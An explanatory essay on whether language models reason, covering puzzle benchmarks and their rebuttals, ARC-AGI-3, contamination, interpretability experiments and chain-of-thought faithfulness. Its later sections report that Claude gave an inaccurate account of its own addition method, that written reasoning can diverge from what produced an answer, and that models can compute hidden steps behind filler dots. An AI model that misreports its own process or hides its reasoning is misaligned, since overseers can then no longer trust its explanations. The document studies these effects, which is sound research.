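Claude 3.7 was also nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger river crossings are rare on the web. If so, the models succeeded with the disks partly because their training data contained similar puzzles, as Kambhampati would predict.

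Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the results a knockout blow in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM). He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but he thinks machines should do better. That demand is reasonable if the question is whether to rely on machines, but it doesn't help to show whether they reason.

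### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the failures came from the design of the experiment. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He objected that a full solution to a large Tower of Hanoi may not fit in a model's output. Some models stopped partway, and their output included a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long.

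Lawsen's own arithmetic shows that the token limit can't be the main explanation. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. He accepts that the collapse came earlier and suggests that models stop because they misestimate the space available. That would explain an unfinished list of moves, but in Apple's data, the typical eight-disk attempt contained an illegal move around move 40, such as putting a large disk on a small one.

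Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

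Lawsen also objected, correctly, that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from the revised paper, but replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

When given only solvable crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did surprisingly well. It solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 moves, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The large puzzle is easier than it sounds because one pair can escort each of the others across in turn, repeating the same two crossings until everyone is over. The smaller puzzles have no such routine. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

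### Small errors over many moves

Another explanation is that models know the procedure but occasionally make mistakes. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting m moves right in a row is pᵐ. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves of the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time. A model can therefore understand the procedure and still often fail on long puzzles.

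A constant error rate per move could explain failures on long puzzles, but it doesn't fit the results on shorter ones. Suppose Claude 3.7 solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, which is a cautious reading of "near-perfect". At the same error rate per move, it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. Apple found almost no correct eight-disk solutions in the model's chains of thought, so the error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle got bigger.

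Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found the same thing with a different puzzle, in which the model sorts a row of items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. With a constant error rate, 78% over 10 steps would mean 0.78³, or 47%, over 30. Guo and colleagues propose a formula in which the risk grows with every step. With their values for GPT-4o, it is:

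P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

The first term is a steady risk of about 2% per step, and the second is the extra risk that builds up as the chain gets longer. The formula gives 34% at 30 steps, but the researchers chose its values to fit these results, so the match doesn't confirm the theory behind the formula. They suspect that the model's attention spreads more thinly as the text grows. In the open models they examined, attention spread as accuracy fell, but both changed with length, so the spread may not have caused the drop.

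The 12 models tested, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 steps. Extra training on 5,000 correct solutions improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than one percentage point. This counts against the idea that models only needed more examples, though 5,000 is few by current standards and the model was small.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model run without extended thinking, had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct. On the 23rd it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and it continued making illegal moves until move 63, the minimum number for six disks, when its output stated that all the disks had reached their destination.

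### Retests with code

Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks. Claude 3.7, o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. He concluded that they understood the algorithm and had failed only at writing out all the moves. But many textbooks and websites include this program, so a model could produce it from memory. The test also doesn't require models to carry out the steps themselves, which is the part they had found hard.

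The river crossing retest by Khan and colleagues is more informative. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were impossible. Khan and colleagues then let it run Python on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first method was wrong, but it ran a simulation, found that the method failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, with the same tools, also started with a wrong method, but it presented the program's invalid result as the answer.

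Both models had access to the interpreter, so access can't explain the difference. o4-mini tested its plan and abandoned it when the test failed, which is one of the things Kempt and Lavie count as reasoning. However, this was a comparison of individual conversations, not an experiment with many repetitions. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models tools more systematically, and report in the abstract of *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* that reasoning models then beat ordinary ones at every level of difficulty.

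Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools defeat the purpose of the test. A teacher who sets an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands integration, which a calculator's answer wouldn't show. This objection is fair when the tool contains the solution. Guo and colleagues gave their models a search program that solves the swapping puzzle, and accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 17–42% to 76–94%, mostly because of the program. The objection is less fair when the model has to invent the method, write the program and notice that it doesn't work, because a person who solved a problem that way would have reasoned, even if a computer carried out the steps.

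### Whether the newest models still fail

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. He added that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", and that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a repeat of the four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, so his statement is the only evidence for the claim so far.

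In the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved more than half of a hard set of problems without tools. Kambhampati thinks Apple exposed the limit of what models can follow from their training, which he calls an inference horizon. He also says newer models seem to have extended that limit, though unevenly.

But even a perfect score would now be hard to interpret. Apple's prompts and results have been on the web since June 2025, and a developer could also write a simulator for all four puzzles and generate any number of training examples. GPT-5.5 might solve the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi because its training gave it a general ability to follow procedures, or because it was trained on that puzzle. A repeat of the experiment would need new puzzles of the same kind as well as the old ones.

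Many of the studies in other lists of failures also used models that developers have since replaced. In February 2026 researchers at Caltech and Stanford published a review called *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, praises it as a thorough classification and takes it to show that reasoning models still have major problems everywhere. He discloses that one of its authors used to work with him. A review of failures helps people decide what to test, but it can't show how often models fail because it only collects failures. The researchers who spoke to Quanta all accepted that negative results, especially for small open models, may not apply to the latest ones.

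### Right answers from the wrong rule

Success on unfamiliar problems can also overstate how well a model reasons. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual puzzles, in which the solver sees a few examples of a grid changing and must apply the same change to a new grid. The models did very well, but when the group asked them to state the rules they had used, many of the rules relied on what the researchers call surface-level "shortcuts".

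Suppose the intended rule is to keep the tallest tower and delete the others. If the tallest tower is also on the left in every example and in the test, "keep the tower on the left" gives the right answer too. A model using that rule would solve this new puzzle but fail on one with the tallest tower on the right.

This makes accuracy weaker evidence of abstraction. However, the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, whether it states the intended rule or a shortcut. A better check is to build puzzles on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for syllogisms by separating validity from plausibility.

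### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the hardest current test of how models handle unfamiliar problems. It consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, there are 135 games, and at least two people without special training solved each one.

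The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. A score below 100% can therefore mean unsolved games, wasted moves or both. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two later models went wrong. In one game, Opus 4.7 misidentified what it saw as a kind of progress timer and based its opening moves on that mistake. In another, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect, but then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. This looks very much like retrieval getting in the way, because GPT-5.5 had found the right idea by observation and then lost it while comparing the game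 to familiar ones.

In September 2026 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes its actions back. The Standard harness is deliberately plain and the same for every company, so ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's context.

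OpenAI had already reported that two such settings roughly tripled the score of one of its models, to 38.3%. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can keep working from it. Without them, a model may lose what it worked out 50 moves ago and have to work it out again.

Part of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore probably reflects memory rather than the ability to infer a rule. The search program in the swapping puzzle can find the solution by itself, but the better harness's summary of the model's notes contains only what the model has already worked out. So it seems right to credit Astra with the 99.9%, as we would credit a person who was allowed a notebook. But it would be wrong to compare that score with the score of another model tested without such a harness.

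Even 62.7% is very hard to reconcile with the view that models can't handle anything far from their training text, because the games come with no text to match. It is compatible with the weaker view that Astra has seen so many games that every new one resembles a combination of old ones. ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games, and a developer could make thousands more in the same style. There is no public information on how many such games Astra was trained on.

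### Unknown training data

All of these tests depend on researchers knowing which problems are unfamiliar to a model, and for the leading models only the developers can find that out.

Mitchell describes a study by Razeghi and co-authors, who knew what was in the training text. They found that some GPT models were much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in that text. Someone who saw only the correct sums would have thought the models could add. Mitchell also reports that Horace He gave GPT-4 similar programming problems from before and after its training data ended in 2021. It solved all 10 of the older problems and none of the 10 newer ones.

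Apple's researchers noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, though human contestants did better in 2025. The most likely reason is that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data.

A model that solves a changed problem may still have seen something similar in training. ThonPy, for example, is an invented version of Python that indexes from one, but MATLAB and R also index from one, and the ThonPy prompt has been public since 2023. A model trained today may have read the paper that contains the test. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect text from the web in bulk.

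A failure is also ambiguous, because we don't know how the model solved the original problem. It may have recalled the answer without having a rule to apply to the new problem. Or it may have a rule that a strong habit overrides, as with the people who judged 798 to be odd. Habit is the better explanation if a reminder or a second attempt corrects the mistake. If no prompt helps, the model probably never had the rule. GPT-4's failure on ThonPy fits neither case clearly, since the prompt had already told it that counting starts from one.

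Researchers can reduce uncertainty about whether a model has seen a problem before by writing new problems after its training has ended and keeping them private. This rules out memorised answers but not memorised methods, because a new problem may still resemble many old ones. Researchers can also examine the network's internal workings, and sometimes trace how it reached an answer without knowing everything in its training data.

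## What happens inside a model when it draws an inference

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, but it is harder to find out what the numbers represent and which of them matter.

Researchers can read a representation by finding a pattern in the activations that correlates with some piece of information. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict the answer to a sum from the activations of Llama 3 8B, and its predictions were accurate from about halfway through the network. The activations therefore contain the answer, but the model may not use it in the form the classifier detected.

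To find out whether the model uses a representation, researchers alter it while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a case in which reading alone would have misled them. They built a tool that estimates which words an activation tends to make a model produce, either immediately or later in the text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name its language, and set it several tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the tool's readings about equally often in all of them. The researchers then replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

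| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Claude must have had some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but evidently didn't get it from the component the researchers swapped. The researchers could read "Spanish" during that task, but the model wasn't using what they read to do it.

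### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The model might do the same, or it might have stored a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

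Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement network that approximately reproduces the model's activations with 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognisable idea. They then traced which features influenced which. The "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". At the same time, the model used a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

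This diagram describes the replacement network, so the researchers tested it by altering Claude's own activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they ran a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California, and when they put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

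A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The second step seems to look up the capital of whichever state the first step supplies. A large alteration can push a network into a condition it would never reach by itself, so a changed answer is not always informative. Here, though, the model gave the specific answer the researchers expected.

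The example was also selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea more systematically, on 50 questions with an unstated step. One was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

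One test suggests that the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. The component for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would just swap the answers. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% in the median case. They found a similar order in the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the readings from Opus 4.5 reached 21, then 42, then 49.

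About 30% of the swaps still failed in the two larger models. The tool may have missed part of the representation, since it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, or the models may have used a shortcut in those cases.

The researchers also removed the ten most active of these word components at each position, across a range of layers. In the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So drawing an unstated conclusion depends on components that the model doesn't need for much of its other work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every output comes from the same kind of word association.

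### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. It used two pathways in parallel, rather than adding the last digits, carrying the one and then adding the tens, as children learn to do. One pathway added rough values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

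This method works as long as the estimate is off by less than five, which is manageable with two-digit numbers. With ten-digit numbers, getting an estimate that close would be nearly as hard as doing the sum, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. The pathway Claude had learned therefore works for small numbers but isn't a general procedure for addition.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. The researchers traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add through a separate process. If so, a model's description of its method is poor evidence of how it got the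 answer.

Claude also used the table of last digits outside explicit sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal Polymer, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Nothing in the citation looks like a sum, so Claude can't have been completing a familiar string such as "36+59=". It had learned a small piece of arithmetic that it could apply in very different settings.

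### Narrow rules and broader structure

Nikankin and colleagues found a more piecemeal process in four older open models, including two versions of Llama 3. For each type of sum, they replaced the activations of individual neurons with those from a different sum to see which neurons affected the answer. In the second half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's correct answers.

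Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns in the numbers, and the right answer scored highest because enough neurons raised its score. The researchers matched 91% of the most influential neurons to a rule of this sort, though they counted an overlap of just over 60% as a match. They conclude that the models use "a bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

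Several heuristics can together pin down one right answer, even if each is a narrow rule. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results that end in 8, and a third for results below 160. Only 158 fits all three. Claude's method for 36 + 59 works in much the same way. Whether such a set of rules amounts to knowing how to subtract depends on how many cases it covers. The schoolbook method covers all of them, but the study looked only at numbers that the model reads as a single token, which for Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000.

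Experiments with artificial data suggest that models sometimes learn the broad structure behind the data and sometimes only narrow rules. In 2023 Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and when they altered the represented board, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. This is good evidence that learning to predict a sequence can teach a model about what produced it. But when Keyon Vafa and co-authors later trained a model on the orbits of planets, it predicted orbits well without learning the law behind them. It failed to apply Newton's mechanics when they adapted it to related physics problems.

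The difference may arise because it's hard to predict legal Othello moves without keeping track of the board, whereas one can extend a smooth curve without knowing what force produces it. Training rewards good predictions, so we should expect it to produce a model of the world only where a simpler method would predict worse.

### Judging whether an argument is valid

Bertolazzi and colleagues, who used syllogisms to show that plausible conclusions mislead models, also looked for the cause inside the network. They averaged a model's activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave them a direction in the space of activations. They obtained a second direction in the same way from judgements of whether single statements were true.

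The directions for validity and plausibility are partly aligned in the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64. Comparisons between validity and two other concepts gave values from −0.17 to 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the later layers flipped many judgements of validity, and the validity direction flipped many judgements of truth. So the models partly confuse whether a conclusion follows with whether it is true, and this affects their answers.

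Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two by shifting the activations away from those typical of judging truth. In Qwen2.5-32B, their measure of bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072, where 0 means that plausibility makes no difference. But accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly. In Qwen3-14B, they report a larger gain in accuracy, from 86.5% to 96.7%.

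They suspect that the confusion comes from the training text, because most valid arguments people write also have true premises. A model would then have few arguments like the one about golden toasters from which to learn the difference. However, the overlap between the directions can't fully explain the bias, because letting the models write out their steps greatly reduced the bias while the directions remained about as similar as before.

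In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used letters instead of animals to keep plausibility from affecting the answers. A typical problem states that A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B", and asks for the truth value of C. The answer is "true", because B is false. If B were also true, the answer would be "false". The researchers ran four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of problems that differed in this way, copied activations from one run into the other, and recorded where this restored the original answer.

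The researchers found that the early layers mostly processed the facts, the middle layers the logical expression, and the late layers the question. This order stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the words. Some attention heads attended from the expression or the question back to the words "true" and "false" in the facts. When the researchers disabled the 64 most specialised heads in Qwen3-14B, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 53.0%, which is close to guessing. Disabling other heads at random did not cause a comparable drop.

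The evidence was weaker for the other model families. Mistral-7B did badly whichever heads the researchers disabled, and Llama 3.1 8B wasn't much better than chance even before they disabled any. The researchers also studied only problems that a model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain failed inferences.

A more important gap is that Chen and colleagues traced how the models fetch and route the premises, but not how they compute "not A or not B" from them. The models may have memorised that step, but that needn't be a defect here. The truth table for "or" has four rows, and a person who knows all four and applies them to the right premises knows everything there is to know about "or" in this kind of logic. Longer inferences are difficult because they require finding the right premises and keeping track of intermediate results, and this is the part for which the study has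 evidence.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar heads in problems with several steps of deduction. Early and middle layers retrieve facts and rules, higher layers combine them, and removing the heads involved harms performance much more than removing random ones. The tests included MMLU, a broad exam that mostly covers academic knowledge. If the heads matter there too, they may have a general function that deduction also uses, rather than being specialised for logic.

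All these heads and directions could coexist with the sensitivity to irrelevant words that Studdiford and Lupyan found in Gemma, because the same network can represent both an argument's content and what follows from it.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also study which training documents made an answer more likely, rather than look for a method in the activations. If a model retrieves its answers, each answer should depend heavily on a few documents that contain it.

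The obvious test would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of documents is impossible. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x on an answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the penalty for predicting document x badly, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L describes how training on the document would push the weights, and ∇f describes how changing the weights would affect f. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training penalty curves in each direction. A document scores highly if extra training on it would make the answer more probable.

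The researchers applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training data. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions.

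The answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never did, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. Each document also usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

A document that helped a model calculate one slope tended to help it calculate others. The same was true in three of the four combinations of model and type of problem, but not for factual questions. For slopes, the 100 most influential documents often included a formula or a piece of code for calculating them. Code was also overrepresented among the most influential documents for mathematical questions in general.

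Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval, because the models combine procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers. They have good evidence against the simplest kind of retrieval, in which a model repeats an answer it has seen. Kambhampati could reply that the models retrieve the procedure and fill in the numbers, but, as with planning, that would stretch "retrieval" to include a student using the formula for a slope.

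The study covers only a small part of the training data and only easy problems, on which the models were already at least 80% accurate. The influence scores are approximations. To check them, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The models predate the large-scale training on checked answers that produced today's reasoning models, so the results concern what a model can learn from text.

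### What remains of "only recombining word forms"

These findings contradict the claim that a model always goes straight from the words in a prompt to words that usually follow them. Claude's answer about Dallas depended partly on Texas, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers substituted another state, the answer changed as it would if the model were making a two-step inference. Bender asks for a theory of how models produce their better-than-random answers. Researchers now have part of such a theory for a few simple kinds of question, and it involves the model reaching intermediate conclusions.

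Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that prompts in different languages can activate something closer to a shared concept than a word form. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the important features that they had identified as multilingual were active in all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each language. The three words for "small" have almost nothing in common as forms, so these results are hard to reconcile with the possible objection that "Texas" inside the model is just another word form, recombined silently. However, the researchers had to apply the new features at about six times their natural strength, so the experiment does not perfectly imitate normal processing.

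The word "haphazardly" in the 2021 description of language models is also wrong for these cases. Gyges reaches the same conclusion from the similarity between text and image networks, but that similarity is only in what researchers can read from the networks. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that models use some of this structure to produce their answers.

This evidence does not contradict the claim that models learn their methods from patterns in text, and Ruis and colleagues' results support that claim. The more modest criticism that these methods are often narrow also stands. Claude's way of adding works for small numbers, Llama subtracts using a patchwork of rules, and the Qwen models confuse validity with truth. None of this shows that a model has one general ability to reason that it can apply to any subject.

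The findings also don't show that a model means anything by its words. The researchers chose the label "Texas" for a group of features, and Drew McDermott would have advised them to call it "G0034". The inference doesn't depend on the label. G0034 would still become active after "Dallas", and replacing it with the group that becomes active after "Oakland" would still change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". For Piantadosi and Hill, who think that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other, this is evidence that the model has part of the concept of Texas. Bender and Koller would want to know what connects G0034 to the actual state, which they can't learn from experiments confined to the inside of the network.

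## Whether the written reasoning steps produce the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of words, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Claude's false account of its own addition is a reason to doubt that these words accurately record how the model reached that answer. But Claude gave that account after it had answered, and a chain of thought comes first, so it could at least have helped to produce the answer.

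Writing out her working in an exam may help a pupil get the right answer, but her answer doesn't necessarily depend on what she wrote. If somebody secretly changed a 7 to a 9 halfway down the page, she might carry the mistake through, or she might still give the right answer because she had already done the sum in her head. Her working may also misdescribe how she got the answer, for example if she copied the answer from a neighbour and then wrote steps that lead to it.

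Writing a chain of thought can improve a language model's accuracy even if the answer doesn't depend on what the chain says. The answer can also depend both on the chain and on something the chain leaves out. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer.

### Why extra tokens add computing power

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 5, then to position 1, stays there for the third swap, and ends at position 3. This is easy to follow one swap at a time, but each position depends on the one before.

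If a transformer has to answer at once, its fixed number of layers cannot track the ball through a long enough list of swaps, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, that token carries the result back to the first layer, and the next pass only has to apply one more swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Their results depend on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

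| Intermediate tokens | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can handle |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Also anything that requires tracking one of a fixed set of states, such as the ball's position |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

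These results, like the related theorem about Turing machines, don't show what training produces. A later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), gives the same general account.

With the cups, the tokens help because they record the result of each swap. If the model wrote a dot after each swap instead, no result would return to the first layer, and the model would still run out of layers on a long list. But dots can help with other problems.

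### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For example, 27, 41 and 42 qualify, because 2 + 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 + 2 both end in 0. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model that answered immediately got 66% right, which the researchers describe as near random, while a model that first produced a row of dots got 100%.

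The dots contain no information, but the network performs a full set of calculations at each one. It can add the first and second numbers at one dot and the first and third at another, then check in a later layer whether any of these sums has a match among the remaining numbers. This works because the sums don't depend on each other. Dots therefore let a transformer do more work in parallel, but not more stages in sequence.

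The model didn't learn to use dots easily. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had the sums of pairs written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, its accuracy on slightly longer lists stayed at about 71%, no better than when it answered at once. In eight of nine runs, training on written steps that depended on earlier steps didn't teach the model to use dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary test questions.

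*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that very large models now carry out several steps of hidden reasoning while they produce dots or count "1 2 3 4 5". The researchers could recover intermediate values from the models' activations at those positions, even though the text showed none of the calculation.

"There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense," William Merrill told Quanta Magazine. His experiment supports this as a possibility, so a rise in accuracy is not enough to show that the words matter. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary chains of thought work like the dots it used.

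### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested whether the words matter by training models on steps that belonged to a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch, so that it had seen nothing else. The intermediate text was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

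f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The log records every cell that the algorithm considers, so a program can check a log line by line, which nobody can do reliably with pages of English.

One model learned from 500,000 mazes with their solutions only. Another also saw the correct log for each maze. For a third, the researchers shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of a search through some other maze, followed by the correct path for its own. They tested the models on new mazes of the same kind and on cave-like mazes with open chambers and loops:

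| Logs in training | New mazes solved | Valid logs among those solved | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled logs wrote a log that was wrong for its maze and then usually gave a correct path, so it can't have found the path by the search it wrote down. The most likely explanation is that it used the extra positions for computation, as the smaller model did with dots, though the researchers didn't look inside the network to check. Consistency across the training logs seems to have mattered more than whether they matched their mazes, because accuracy first fell when only some of the logs were shuffled and recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%.

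The model trained on correct logs is a less extreme case, since nearly all its solutions to ordinary mazes came with a valid log. The connection weakened on harder problems. In a version trained on fewer mazes, 93.2% of correct solutions to the easiest mazes had valid logs, compared with 51.8% for the hardest mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that when intermediate tokens help, it isn't because of what they mean to a human reader. They have shown that this can be true, and they report similar results after further training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data. But their training examples contained steps deliberately made irrelevant to the problem. A commercial model learned from text in which the steps usually lead to the conclusion, so it may have learned to use them. To find out, researchers have to alter the steps that such a model writes.

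### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They took one step of a chain of thought, slightly changed the numbers in it, and asked for the answer straight away. If the model's confidence in its original answer hardly moved, the step had little effect. They repeated the test after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps, because a step can look useless only because the same information appears elsewhere. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

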